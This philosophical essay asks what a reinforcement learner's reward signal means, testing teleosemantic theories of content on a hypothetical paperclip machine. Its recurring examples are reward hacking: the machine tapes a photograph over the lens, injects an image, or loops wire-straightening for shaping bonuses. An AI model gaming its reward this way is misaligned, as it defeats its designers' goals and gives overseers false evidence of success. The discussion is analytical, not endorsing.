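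A theory of content has to allow for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes one that doesn't, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory. It holds that a state is about whatever causes it. Suppose Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat. Because a fox caused her belief, the theory implies that beliefs of this type are about cats or small foxes, so her belief is true. The same reasoning makes every other apparent mistake true as well.

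The frog raises two problems. The disjunction problem is to explain why its state is about flies rather than the broader category "flies or pellets". The distality problem is to explain why the state is about flies rather than the spots they produce on the retina. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, distinguish the problems by time. A fly and a pellet are alternative causes at the same stage of the causal chain, whereas a fly comes earlier in the chain than the retinal spot it produces.

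Petersen's two tricks with the paperclip machine each raise a different problem. A photograph over the lens replaces the paperclips, as the pellet replaces the fly, so it raises the disjunction problem. An injected image enters at a stage where real paperclips also produce an image, so it raises the distality problem. A theory can solve one problem without solving the other. Even if a reward of 40 is about what is in front of the camera rather than about pixels, it could still be about paperclips or photographs of them.

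### Why frequencies are not enough

One might hope to determine a signal's content from the frequencies in the training record. Roche and Sober examine theories of this kind, which use only a list of possible causes and the probabilities that connect them with the signal.

Suppose that in 1,000 rounds, paperclips are on the bench in 600 and a photograph of paperclips is over the lens in 50, never both. The camera image shows paperclips in 590 of the 600 rounds, because the lens fogs up in ten, and in 45 of the 50, because the tape slips in five. The reward is high exactly when the image shows paperclips, so it is high in 635 rounds.

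One possible rule is that a signal is about the cause that makes it most probable. This rule picks the image, because the reward is high in 100% of the rounds in which the image shows paperclips. The reward is high in 98.3% of the rounds with paperclips and in 97.7% of the rounds with either paperclips or a photograph, so the rule ranks "paperclips" above "paperclips or photographs", as the designers would want. As with the button in the strawberry example, the nearer cause always ranks at least as high as the more distant one. If paperclips affect the reward only through the image, the probability of a high reward given paperclips is a weighted average of its probability with the image and its lower probability without it, so it cannot exceed the probability with the image.

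The reverse rule is that a signal is about whatever is most probable given the signal. This rule can rank the paperclips above the image, for example if paperclips are nearly always on the bench and the program often gives a high reward for a blurred picture. But it fails on the disjunction problem, because "paperclips or a photograph" is true whenever "paperclips" is, and so can never be less probable. Paperclips are present in 92.9% of the rounds with a high reward, and paperclips or a photograph in 100%.

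Roche and Sober consider eight such rules and 240 combinations of them. Some rules solve the disjunction problem and others solve the distality problem, but no rule or combination solves both. The test is lenient, because a rule passes if it picks out the right cause for even one set of probabilities. They see some promise in one response to this result. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián likewise argue that recent theories based on information do not fully solve the problem of error and that they attribute content to the wrong stage of the chain.

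Engineers often use "representation" in this statistical sense, for any internal state that carries information about something. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that this sense doesn't determine which of several things a state represents. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. They carry information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture, so in this sense they represent all three. Carrying information also doesn't account for error. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image may reach left for something on the right, even though her visual system carries as much information about the scene as before.

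Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a similar objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large neural networks converge because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence is that different networks increasingly treat the same inputs as similar. Landau and Keren reply that this does not show what the networks' internal states are about, since the states may covary with distant objects, nearer causes and background conditions. Two paperclip machines might treat exactly the same situations as similar because both track paperclips, or because both track images of them.

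Fodor's own solution was to look at which causal links depend on which others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he published this asymmetric dependence theory in 1987 and refined it in 1990. On this theory, Joan's belief is about cats because its link to foxes depends on its link to cats. If cats no longer triggered the belief, foxes wouldn't either, but cats could still trigger it if she learned to recognise foxes.

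The theory gives a less welcome result for the frog, suggesting that its state is about small dark moving things rather than flies. If all flies turned white, the frog would ignore them but still snap at pellets, so the pellets' effect does not depend on the flies'. Both effects depend on the frog's response to small dark moving things. But they also depend on its response to spots on the retina, so the state might be about those instead. A defender can reply that no single spot underlies every response, since a fly produces a different one at each distance and angle. This reply is less helpful for the paperclip machine, because a few lines of code in the reward function define what all the rewarded images have in common. The photograph would still earn 40 if real paperclips became invisible to the camera, but neither would earn anything if the program stopped responding to the image. The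 theory therefore suggests that the reward is about the image, and that it is not false when a photograph produces it.

### Functions and learned routes

Dretske says that a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and has a probability of 1, given the state and normal background conditions. A state therefore cannot indicate something false, but it can fail to indicate what it has the function of indicating, just as a damaged pineal gland can fail to secrete melatonin even though that is its function. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Most of these philosophers hold that a part's function is what earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection to keep them.

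In 1986 Dretske himself illustrated a difficulty with the example of some ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down to the oxygen-free sediment where they can live. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up to their deaths. The bacteria's own magnets have then indicated wrongly if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured the magnets for indicating both, since they indicate the water by indicating the field. So the appeal to function does not solve the distality problem.

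His solution has three steps, which Garson illustrates in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* with a kangaroo rat that has to avoid rattlesnakes. If the rat could detect snakes only by sight, we would have no reason to say that its inner state was about snakes rather than snake-shaped patterns on its retina. Now suppose it can also detect them by sound. Either stimulus alone produces the same state, so the state is not specifically about the sight or the sound. But it could still be about "this sight or that sound".

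The last step is to add learning. The rat can learn to associate new stimuli, such as a smell, with snakes, and these then trigger the same state. In spring the triggers might be the sight and the sound, and by autumn two smells as well. The list is finite at any one time, but because it can change, the state's function throughout the rat's life has to be described in terms of the snake rather than any fixed list of triggers.

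On this account, if a frog has only one fixed way of detecting flies, it is indeterminate whether its internal state represents the fly or the spot on its retina. The reward signal is indeterminate in the same way, because the reward function has one camera and doesn't learn new signs of paperclips. Nothing in how it works makes a signal of 40 represent the bench rather than the image.

The learning requirement seems too strict for animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the 1986 proposal appears to rule out misrepresentation by innate perceptual systems. By 1988, Dretske seems to have dropped the general requirement, although he still required learning for content that explains behaviour and gave desires a separate account. But without the requirement, it is again unclear why an innate system's signals should be about distant objects.

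### The use of the signal and its trigger

Ruth Millikan's theory, which she set out in 1984 and 1989, explains what a signal represents by what happens after it. Every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and natural selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors survive only when there was danger, so a splash means that there is danger here and now. It means this even if most splashes are false alarms, because the content depends on the occasions when the response helped the beavers. On Dretske's strict notion of indication, a signal this unreliable would not indicate danger.

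In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. Its function is to feed the frog, and it has done so only when there was food where the tongue landed. The state therefore means that frog food is there, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. This also deals with the distality problem, even for a frog that never learns, because neither retinal spots nor reflected light can feed the frog.

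In the workshop, the consumer of the reward signal is the learning process, which strengthens whatever the machine did before the reward arrived. If the learning process is there to produce a good paperclip maker, it succeeds in the normal way only when a reward of 40 goes with forty paperclips. Strengthening the taping up of a photograph would produce a bad paperclip maker. So if that is what the learning process is for, then on Millikan's theory the reward is a report about paperclips, and the photograph makes it false.

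Critics complain that the theory builds too much into the content. A fly does the frog no good if it carries a disease, or if a crow is standing nearby, so the state might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan answers that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing such a specific report only if it were sensitive to signs of infection and crows. The same worry applies to the paperclip machine. Forty paperclips do its designers no good if nobody will buy them, so without some limit like Millikan's, the machine's report would mean "forty paperclips that serve our purpose" rather than "forty paperclips".

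Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures, the kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favours the mutation only for that reason. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state is about the absence of snorf. Pietroski finds this absurd, since a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would happily join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag in the middle. Millikan accepts the implication. A machine that pursues images of paperclips, in a workshop where this has always produced paperclips, is in much the same position as the kimu, because its training was good for making paperclips but it responds to images.

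On Karen Neander's theory, which she developed at length in 2017, what a signal is about depends on what triggers it. A perceptual state is about whatever natural selection favoured the perceptual system for responding to, and selection can only have favoured a sensitivity that the system had. Her main example is the toad, which has cells that fire when a worm crawls past. Balthazar explains in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that varying one property at a time shows what the cells respond to. They fire at a worm-shaped strip of cardboard that moves like a worm, but not at food that lacks this shape and movement, so they respond to long, thin things that move lengthwise rather than to food.

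By the same reasoning, the frog's state means that something small, dark and moving is present, so the pellet does not make it false. The frog can still be wrong. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay station in the brain, may for example try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own leg.

Garson calls the disagreement about worms and snacks the vertical problem. Millikan and Neander agree that the toad's state is about an object in the world, and disagree only about which property of the object it represents. Other philosophers have argued for "fly" or for "small, dark, moving frog food". Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that no existing account solves the problem and offers another. Dennett thinks there need not be a fact about which of these the state represents.

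To rule out light on the retina as the content of a visual signal, Neander adds a condition about means and ends. The visual system responds to light on the retina in order to respond to objects, and not the other way round. When a system has the function of responding to one cause as a means of responding to another, its signal represents the second.

Neander's theory is about animal senses, but one can apply her test to the reward function. Forty paperclips in a closed box get no reward, but a photograph of forty paperclips gets a reward of 40, so the program is sensitive to the outlines of paperclips in front of the camera and not to the metal. It responds to pixels as a means of responding to the scene, so by her test its signal is about the scene. An injected image makes the signal false, but a photograph does not, because the outlines are in front of the camera.

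### Does perceptual constancy secure the object?

Neander's condition about means and ends may identify a signal's content with too distant a cause. Schulte's *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018) tries to repair her theory, and Garson recounts one of its examples. Suppose an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads snap only at the red ones because they need potassium. The toad's visual system responds to the colour as a means of responding to the potassium, so Neander's condition implies that the toad sees the insect as rich in potassium. But she holds that perception represents surface features such as colour, not hidden ones such as chemical make-up.

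Schulte's alternative relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perception stable while the input to the senses changes. A ball does not seem to grow as it flies towards you, although its image on your retina does, and white paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. In Schulte's example, a toad responds to an object one centimetre tall whether it is about 29 centimetres away, where its image takes up 2 degrees of the visual field, or less than 2 centimetres away, where it takes up 32 degrees. The object is present every time the toad's cells respond normally, but no single pattern on the retina is. Schulte concludes that the system's function is to respond to the object, not to any particular pattern.

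One could still say that the cells respond to "a 2-degree pattern or a 32-degree pattern or …", since some pattern on this list is always present. Schulte therefore adds a naturalness condition, under which the content is the least disjunctive normal cause. He also adds an immediacy condition, which selects the nearer cause when two are equally natural, so the toad in the potassium example sees something red.

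Garson has three objections. The first is that constancy is just one way for many different inputs to produce the same inner state, and Dretske had already described the general case in 1986. A rat that recognises a snake by sight, sound or touch does this without a constancy mechanism, and Schulte's argument would work equally well for the rat. Garson compares Schulte to someone who takes an argument that knowledge requires true belief and concludes from it that knowledge requires justified true belief. Schulte could reply that his theory covers only perception, and that perceptions belong to a single sense. Garson thinks the more general theory is better, other things being equal.

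Garson also considers the naturalness condition ad hoc, because it gives the right answer only by Schulte's stipulation that disjunctive contents do not count. Dretske needs no such principle, since some animals can in fact learn new signs of the same thing. Garson corrects Dretske on one point, denying that the rat's state is about a finite list of stimuli at each moment and about snakes over its lifetime. No mechanism found throughout the species has the function of responding to that list. The mechanism's function is to respond to whatever stimuli learning recruits. Garson's last objection is that the immediacy condition answers the wrong question. If we are choosing between redness and potassium, we already agree that the toad's state is about the insect, so the choice belongs to the vertical problem.

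Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms fail and that the return to Dretske has two fundamental problems, an empirical one and one about changing response functions. Both might be serious. On this theory, an animal that saw well but could not learn new signs of its prey would not count as seeing objects, so the theory depends on how widespread this kind of learning is. And if learning can create functions, as many of these philosophers believe, then a rat that learns to use a smell may acquire a new function of responding to that smell. The list of stimuli would then return, and it would grow each time the rat learned to use a new one.

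Garson and Schulte agree that many different inputs must lead to one state, but disagree about why the state doesn't simply represent the list of those inputs. Each proposal relies on an assumption that is not obviously true. Garson's correction works only if the function belongs to the general mechanism rather than to each association it forms. Schulte's condition works for animals that do not learn, but it assumes that "fly" is less disjunctive than a list of retinal patterns because of how the world is, and not because of the words we have.

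Balthazar raises a difficulty that matters more for machines. The ability to cope with changing input can settle which cause a signal represents only if the system used that ability while acquiring its function. The ancestors of a species might always have lived under the same light, with eyes that could have coped with other light but never had to. Every time they saw a certain colour, the same pattern of light would have reached the retina, so constancy gives no reason to say that the signal represents the colour rather than the pattern. The same problem arises when engineers train a machine under one lamp with a fixed camera. Even if its reward function could recognise paperclips in any light, it would not have done so during training.

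He considers this a minor complaint. His main argument comes from the physics of colour. The light that reaches the eye from a surface is the product

illumination × reflectance × transmittance,

where reflectance is the share of light that the surface reflects and transmittance is the share that passes through whatever lies between it and the eye. If the air is clear, a white sheet that reflects 90% of 10 units of light sends 9 units to the eye, and so does a grey sheet that reflects 30% of 30 units. The visual system has to work back from the product to the factors, and the product alone is not enough to do so. Balthazar argues that some proximal stimulation remains common to all the occasions on which a constancy mechanism produces a given perception, so the content stays indeterminate even when the light varies.

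If Schulte is nevertheless right, a reward function that gives 40 for the same pile in bright and dim light, close up and far away, represents something in front of the camera rather than pixels. But the photograph is also in front of the camera. To exclude it, the program would have to respond to something a flat picture lacks, such as the way near paperclips shift relative to far ones when the camera moves.

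### Where a machine's signals get their functions

Dretske, Millikan, Neander and Schulte all rely on functions, which in frogs come from natural selection. An artificial system can get functions from its designers' intentions or from selection during training. Landau and Keren suggest that learning and design can both give a system functions, as evolution does, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose theory of content allows for either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trackpad, which has the function of moving the cursor because someone designed it to do so.

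The encyclopedia also explains why philosophers of mind tend to avoid functions that come from designers' intentions. A theory of how anything comes to be about anything cannot start from designers whose thoughts are already about something. Engineers can still use these functions, since nobody doubts that designers can think about paperclips. But the machine's signals then get their content from people, as the words on a label do.

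The table compares the two sources, using the paperclip machine and the strawberry labels that User2 gave by pressing a button.

| Case | If the designers' intentions give the function | If selection in training gives the function |
|---|---|---|
| A hand-written reward function outputs 40 for a photograph | The report is false | No verdict, because training did not shape the program |
| A reward function trained on User2's labels accepts a plastic strawberry like those she had labelled as real | The report is false | The report is correct, because training favoured agreement with her labels |
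| A unit in the trained agent responds to a photograph, and training contained only real paperclips | False if the designers meant the unit to detect paperclips, otherwise no verdict | Unsettled, because paperclips and images of them always came together |
| The same unit responds to a photograph, and photographs often earned reward in training | False if the designers meant the unit to detect paperclips, otherwise no verdict | The report is correct, because responding to photographs helped to earn reward |

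A hand-written reward can get its function only from its designers' intentions, and those intentions make it a report about paperclips. But designers rarely have intentions about a particular unit inside the agent, and may not know it exists, so any function the unit has will usually come from training.

Training differs from evolution in a way that affects Millikan's answer to the distality problem. A family of frogs that lived on pellets would have died out, because frogs needed food to survive and reproduce, and neither pellets nor retinal spots could feed them. Training changes the agent only according to the reward number. A photograph that produces a 40 therefore strengthens the agent's behaviour exactly as much as forty paperclips do, so images can sustain a policy.

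If no photograph ever appeared in training, every link in the causal chain contributed to selection. The encyclopedia describes the same difficulty in biology. A new form of haemoglobin spreads through a population of antelopes because it increases their uptake of oxygen, which lets them reach higher ground, where richer pasture improves their health. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, so its history does not single out one of them as its function. An agent's response to paperclips similarly led to paperclips on the bench, then to images of them and then to reward. Neander's distinction between means and ends could single out one effect, but it gives opposite results for the designers' intentions and for training. The designers wanted the machine to respond to images as a means of keeping track of paperclips, whereas in training, keeping track of paperclips was useful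 only as a means of getting images that earned a high number.

Language models present a similar choice between the world and the text people write about it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses an experiment by Abdou and colleagues, who gave models prompts containing colour words. Words for similar colours produced similar patterns of activity, and the match with a standard map of colours was modest but statistically significant. Williams warns that a match with one structure may be a by-product of a match with another that explains the model's behaviour more directly. The models' patterns of activity might match the colours only because they match the way people use colour words.

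Williams argues that such a match could give a model content about the real world if the model uses it and this use explains how the model succeeds at some task. Which task it is therefore matters. If success means predicting the next word, the structure of the text may explain it without any reference to the colours. A match with the colours themselves explains more when success means giving true answers about them. Williams takes seriously the possibility that models trained on text represent the world, but he acknowledges that being confined to text seems to keep them from the right sort of task. Landau and Keren similarly recommend asking what a network's internal states do in a particular task and examining which parts of the network use them.

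Both sources of function lie at least partly in the past, which leads to an old objection. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman behaves just like Davidson but has no history of selection, so on most theories based on function his states are not about anything. Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but thinks he would acquire it as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from the results.

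Two paperclip machines could pose the same puzzle. Suppose one trains only with real paperclips, the other trains with a mixture of paperclips and photographs of them, and by coincidence they end up with identical programs. If training gives their internal states their functions, those states may differ in content, even though the machines are the same inside and would do the same thing the next time a photograph was within reach.

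## Does a command get its content in the same way as a report?

The theories that philosophers tested on the frog explain what a report is about, and most of them start from what causes or accompanies a signal. Petersen asked about the reward as a directive, and a directive is usually about something that does not exist yet. An order for forty paperclips cannot get its content from those paperclips, because nobody has made them when the order arrives. It makes more sense to look at what the order brings about.

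Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, explains the difference with a grocery list. If the list and the bag don't match, someone using the list to shop should change what is in the bag, while someone using it as an inventory should change the list. The words may be identical in both cases, so whether the list is a directive or a report depends on how it is used. Similarly, a display above the workbench that shows "40" could be an order for forty paperclips or a count of the ones already there.

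Effects form a chain just as causes do, so directives have a distality problem too. The machine moves its gripper, a paperclip lands on the pile, the camera records it, the reward rises and the learning process strengthens the behaviour. If the signal is a report, a rule that favours the nearest link favours the image over the paperclips, because the image is closer to the reward signal. If the signal is a directive, the same rule favours the paperclips, because they come sooner after the machine's decision to act.

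### A signal that does both jobs

Millikan proposes that some representations are descriptive and directive at once. A honeybee's waggle dance is an example. Its direction and length correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, and the bees that follow the dance fly there. The dance both represents where the nectar is and directs the bees to it, so they need no separate desire to connect the two. Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, also allows for representations with both kinds of content, and notes that philosophers have paid little explicit attention to distinguishing the two kinds.

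A reward signal works as both a report and an instruction. The learning process uses a reward of 40 as information about how the last action went and, in the same step, makes that action more likely. The report and the instruction can fail separately. If the reward is high by accident, the report is false even though the learning process carries out the instruction. If a bug stops the learning process from updating the policy, the instruction isn't carried out, though the report may be true.

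Philosophers disagree in a similar way about pleasure and pain. Carruthers (2023) compares evaluativism, which says that pleasure and pain represent how good or bad something is, with imperativism, which says that they command "more of this!" or "less of this!" with varying strength. An imperativist who treats the paperclip machine's reward signal as a command still needs a theory of what it commands. After the machine tapes up a photograph and receives 40, "more of this" could mean more taping, more images of paperclips or more paperclips. Taping up another photograph would easily fulfil only the first two.

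### Results that satisfy and reinforce

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske held that a desire is for the result that reinforces behaviour. If a thirsty rat presses a lever and gets water, it becomes more likely to press the lever the next time it is thirsty. Water reinforces the lever-pressing, so the rat's desire is for water.

In the workshop, bending wire produces paperclips, an image of them and a high number. As long as training contains only real paperclips, Dretske's proposal gives no reason to pick one of these over the others as the content. If the machine earns reward by taping up a photograph, it becomes more likely to do so again, even though there are no paperclips. The proposal then supports the image over the paperclips.

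Jamie Whyte added a second condition in "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991). Getting what we want usually makes the desire go away, at least for a while. This alone would not identify what we want, since a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food. But losing our appetite this way doesn't make us more likely to drink sour milk when we are next hungry. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, combines the two conditions, so that a result *G* satisfies a desire *D* if *D* causes some action, the action causes *G*, *G* makes *D* go away, and *D*'s going away makes the same action more likely the next time *D* is present. Chandler notes that Dretske's account is similar.

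An ordinary reinforcement learner may have no internal state that goes away, since more reward is always better. Suppose the engineers give the machine a state that is on while an order is open and switches off when the reward reaches 40. Making forty paperclips switches it off and reinforces the bending of wire. So the paperclips meet all of Whyte's conditions, but the image and the number also meet them, because the paperclips switch the state off only through the image and the number.

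Whyte saw that his criteria could pick the wrong result. If Prema wants real cherries but can't tell them from good imitations, eating an imitation will end her desire and reinforce whatever she did to get it. He therefore considered only normal conditions, by which he meant those in which a result would go on satisfying and reinforcing however much the person's perception improved. With a sharper sense of taste, Prema would reject the imitations but still accept the cherries.

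A second camera could reveal to the paperclip machine that the photograph is flat, but adding the camera does not by itself change the reward. The old reward function still counts outlines and still outputs 40. Somebody has to rewrite it so that flatness matters, and they would do this only because they already think the reward should be about paperclips. If they cared about colour instead, they could use the better cameras to reject brass paperclips. Anandi Hattiangadi made the same objection to Whyte in 2007, arguing that one can't decide what counts as an improvement in perception without already assuming what the person wants. So Whyte's account implies that the reward is about paperclips only with the help of an assumption that the account was supposed to replace.

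Whyte's theory also needs an addition to cover desires that a person can't live to see satisfied, such as a desire to be cremated. Whyte wanted to start from simple desires, use them to determine what people's beliefs are about, and then use the beliefs to determine what the remaining desires are for. On his view, a belief is true in the circumstances where the actions it helps to cause would succeed, whatever desire it combines with. Chandler objects that this process cannot get started. Suppose we know what a desire for chocolate is for, and we want to interpret a belief that sends people to the fridge. The same belief may combine with a desire to hide the chocolate from the children, so we need to know the content of that desire too. If the belief combines with no other desire, we can work out its content, but we can't then use it to interpret further desires. Knowing what one simple reward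 is about would therefore not automatically tell us the content of a machine's more complicated goals.

### Effects that selection favoured

David Papineau also begins with desires, but he looks at why they exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a desire is for the effect it has the biological purpose of producing, meaning the effect that led natural selection or individual learning to favour it. A belief is true in the circumstances that guarantee that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. If you go to the fridge because of your hunger and a belief, and going there would satisfy your hunger only if it contained food, then the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

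One difficulty is that we have many desires that no selection process could have favoured. The encyclopedia's examples include the desire to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, which none of our ancestors did, and the desire for sunny weather, which does not help bring it about. Papineau could reply that people form new desires by recombining concepts that got their content from simpler desires, though according to the encyclopedia he would have to work this out in detail.

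A more serious problem for the paperclip machine is that even a simple desire has many effects that selection favoured, as the antelopes' haemoglobin does. A desire for food leads to bodily movements, then to eating, absorbing nutrients and finally greater biological fitness. Every desire that evolution favoured leads to fitness if it works as it should, so perhaps hunger, thirst and fear are all really desires to reproduce.

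In training, the reward number plays the role that fitness plays in evolution. If the last effect in the chain fixes the content, every goal of every trained machine is a desire for reward. This would make the number reading true, but the same reasoning would make hunger a desire for descendants, which most people do not find convincing.

Papineau's solution is to look at a desire's specific function. He analyses the organism as a system of cooperating parts until the desire appears as a single part that he does not analyse further. The specific function is the immediate effect that this part has the job of producing. This excludes nutrients and fitness, which come later. According to the encyclopedia, it is controversial whether this solution removes all of the indeterminacy.

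The movements of the machine's gripper vary from day to day, so the method does not stop at them. If the wire is on the left, the gripper moves left, and if the wire is tangled, the gripper pulls it straight first. The nearest effect that all these movements have in common is a paperclip on the bench. They also all lead to the image, but it comes afterwards. If the goal's function is to produce whatever its varied movements have in common, and we take the nearest such effect, the directive is about the paperclips.

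This argument works only if the machine has never earned reward in another way. If training also rewarded taping up photographs of paperclips, the goal has only sometimes produced paperclips, and the nearest effect common to all the rewarded cases is a scene in front of the camera that looks like paperclips. If the machine has also earned reward by injecting an image, the nearest common effect is the image. On Papineau's account, the goal's content depends on how the machine earned reward during training, so designers who want the goal to be about paperclips have to keep these tricks out of training, and they would have to know about every trick that succeeded.

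### Treating something as a reward

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) gives learning a different role. Desire is linked to action, pleasure and reward, but on Schroeder's theory only the link to reward makes something a desire. To want something is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing it contributes to the signal that drives reward-based learning. You want your team to win if believing it has won tends to produce that signal in you, even if you can do nothing to help.

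A machine could have desires of this kind without being conscious. But to say what it wants, we must first find the representation that produces its learning signal. In the paperclip machine, this is the reward function's count when it finds forty matching shapes in an image. The machine wants whatever that count represents, which could be forty paperclips or patterns of pixels. So to apply Schroeder's theory, we also need a theory of what reports represent. The count represents paperclips on Millikan's theory if the learning process is there to produce a good paperclip maker, but it represents only the scene on Neander's test.

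The answer also depends on what we include in the machine. The count belongs to the reward function, which may run on a separate computer. If we consider only the agent, the part that learns, then it receives a number from outside and can learn without representing paperclips. The nearest thing it would have to a desire would be for a high number. The engineers could therefore change the answer by redrawing the machine's boundary on a diagram, without making any physical change.

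Schroeder's theory has another awkward consequence when engineers switch off learning, as they often do once a system is good enough. The machine would go on bending wire as before, but without a learning signal, it is hard to see how the theory could attribute a desire to it.

### Corrections to an expectation

Many learning algorithms do not use the reward directly. They compare it with the reward they expected and learn from the difference, the reward prediction error. Suppose the machine expects an average reward of 30 for bending wire, and this time the reward is 40. If *V* is the expected reward and *r* the actual one, the error is

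δ = *r* − *V* = 40 − 30 = 10.

The algorithm then adds a fraction of the error to its expectation. If the fraction is 0.1, the new expectation is 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 31.

Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, asks what such a signal represents. A 2014 blog post with the same title sets out his argument and the experiments behind it. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that had learned that a sound or a flash of light preceded a squirt of juice by about a second. When juice came without the warning, the neurons fired more than usual. When the warning came first, they fired more at the warning and did not react to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped when it was due. Their activity matched the difference between what the monkey got and what it expected. The neurons could not simply be signalling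 juice or pleasure, because expected juice had no effect on them and a flash of light did.

Shea argues that a prediction error has the content of both a report and a directive. As a report, it represents that the expected reward for an action differs from the current feedback, and by how much. Its directive content is that the system should revise the expectation in proportion. Both parts concern the content of another representation, which makes the signal metarepresentational. It is like the remark that the price on a tag is lower than last week, which concerns what the tag represents. A remark that the tag came out of a dot-matrix printer is also about a representation, but it isn't metarepresentational because it doesn't concern the tag's content.

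If Shea is right, the prediction error is about the machine's own expectation, not about paperclips or images of them. Suppose the machine tapes up a photograph for the first time, expecting no reward, and receives 40. The error is 40, and the expected reward for taping rises from 0 to 4. The error's report is true, because the expectation was 40 below the feedback, and the algorithm carries out its instruction to raise the expectation. Nothing has gone wrong with the prediction error, even though there are no paperclips on the bench.

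The mistake, if there is one, must be in the feedback. As the blog post points out, nothing intrinsic to the algorithm makes it about reward, because what it predicts depends on how someone has connected it to the world and to the rest of the system. The same subtraction could correct a rainfall forecast. Shea's theory explains how a learning signal can command something without any mention of paperclips, but we still need another account of *r* and *V*.

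In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) discuss the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on the errors. They use Millikan's ideas to argue that the predictions represent states of the outside world. An error then represents the difference between a prediction and the state of affairs it predicts, rather than a difference between two representations. If the machine's expectation were a prediction about the bench in this sense, the error of 40 after the photograph would be false, because it would represent forty more paperclips than expected. But this holds only if the system has the function of predicting paperclips, and a learner that changes solely in response to the reward number may have no such function.

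Pain and Mann also describe two ways to reduce an error of this kind. The brain can revise its prediction, or it can act to make its input match the prediction. Someone who wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner can turn on the light and discover a pile of clothes. Revising the prediction treats it as a report, while acting to fulfill it treats it as a directive. A machine that predicted forty paperclips could make its input match by making the paperclips or by obtaining a photograph of them.

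### What a number means

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) ask what the number 7 could mean, rather than what causes a reward or what effects it has. They borrow from linguistics the distinction between syntax, which is the form of expressions and the rules for combining them, and semantics, which is their meaning. "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and its passive version differ in syntax but describe the same event. In reinforcement learning, individual rewards correspond to words, and the rules for adding them up over time and weighting them by probability correspond to grammar. The meaning is a preference over policies, which is a ranking of ways of behaving.

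On this view, a reward of 40 has no meaning on its own. Suppose the machine gets 40 a round for making paperclips and 10 for standing idle. Over ten rounds, working earns 400 and idling 100. If the designers double each reward and then add 3 to it, the totals become 830 and 230, but working still ranks above idling. Both sets of rewards express the same preference, so they mean the same thing. That the number 40 matches the forty paperclips on the bench is irrelevant to the directive.

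Designers can reward something that is not part of the goal. Imagine that they add 5 to the reward whenever the machine straightens a piece of wire, to encourage it along the way. The machine could repeatedly straighten a wire and bend it back, collecting 5 each time it straightens the wire, without ever finishing a paperclip. If it also loses 5 whenever it bends the wire back, the cycle gains it nothing. Abel and Ho describe a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues, who showed that unless extra rewards take this form, a difference between the values assigned to successive situations, they may change which behaviour is best. With the penalty in place, the 5 is part of a longer expression that still means what it meant before, and does not itself mean "get straight wire".

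Some preferences cannot be put into rewards of the usual kind. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step and not on the whole history. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that there are ways of dividing policies into good and bad that no Markov reward function can express. A small example shows how this can happen. The machine works at bench A, then at bench B, then at A again, and so on, and at each bench it uses steel or brass wire. The designers don't mind which metal it uses, as long as it uses the same one at both benches. Let *A*<sub>s</sub> and *A*<sub>b</sub> be the rewards for steel and brass at the first bench, *B*<sub>s</sub> and *B*<sub>b</sub> those at the second, and γ the factor by which a reward counts for less when it comes one step later. For steel at both benches to beat steel followed by brass, we need

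*A*<sub>s</sub> + γ*B*<sub>s</sub> > *A*<sub>s</sub> + γ*B*<sub>b</sub>, and so *B*<sub>s</sub> > *B*<sub>b</sub>.

Let *B*<sub>b</sub> and *B*<sub>s</sub> be the rewards for using brass and steel at the second bench. For brass at both benches to beat brass followed by steel, we need *B*<sub>b</sub> > *B*<sub>s</sub>. For steel at both benches to beat steel followed by brass, we need *B*<sub>s</sub> > *B*<sub>b</sub>. No numbers satisfy both conditions, but a reward that also depends on the wire used at the previous bench can produce both preferences.

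The photograph has the same limitation. If the reward depends only on the current image, it cannot express "forty paperclips, unless you covered the lens an hour ago". It may therefore not convey what the designers want, even if the machine interprets it perfectly.

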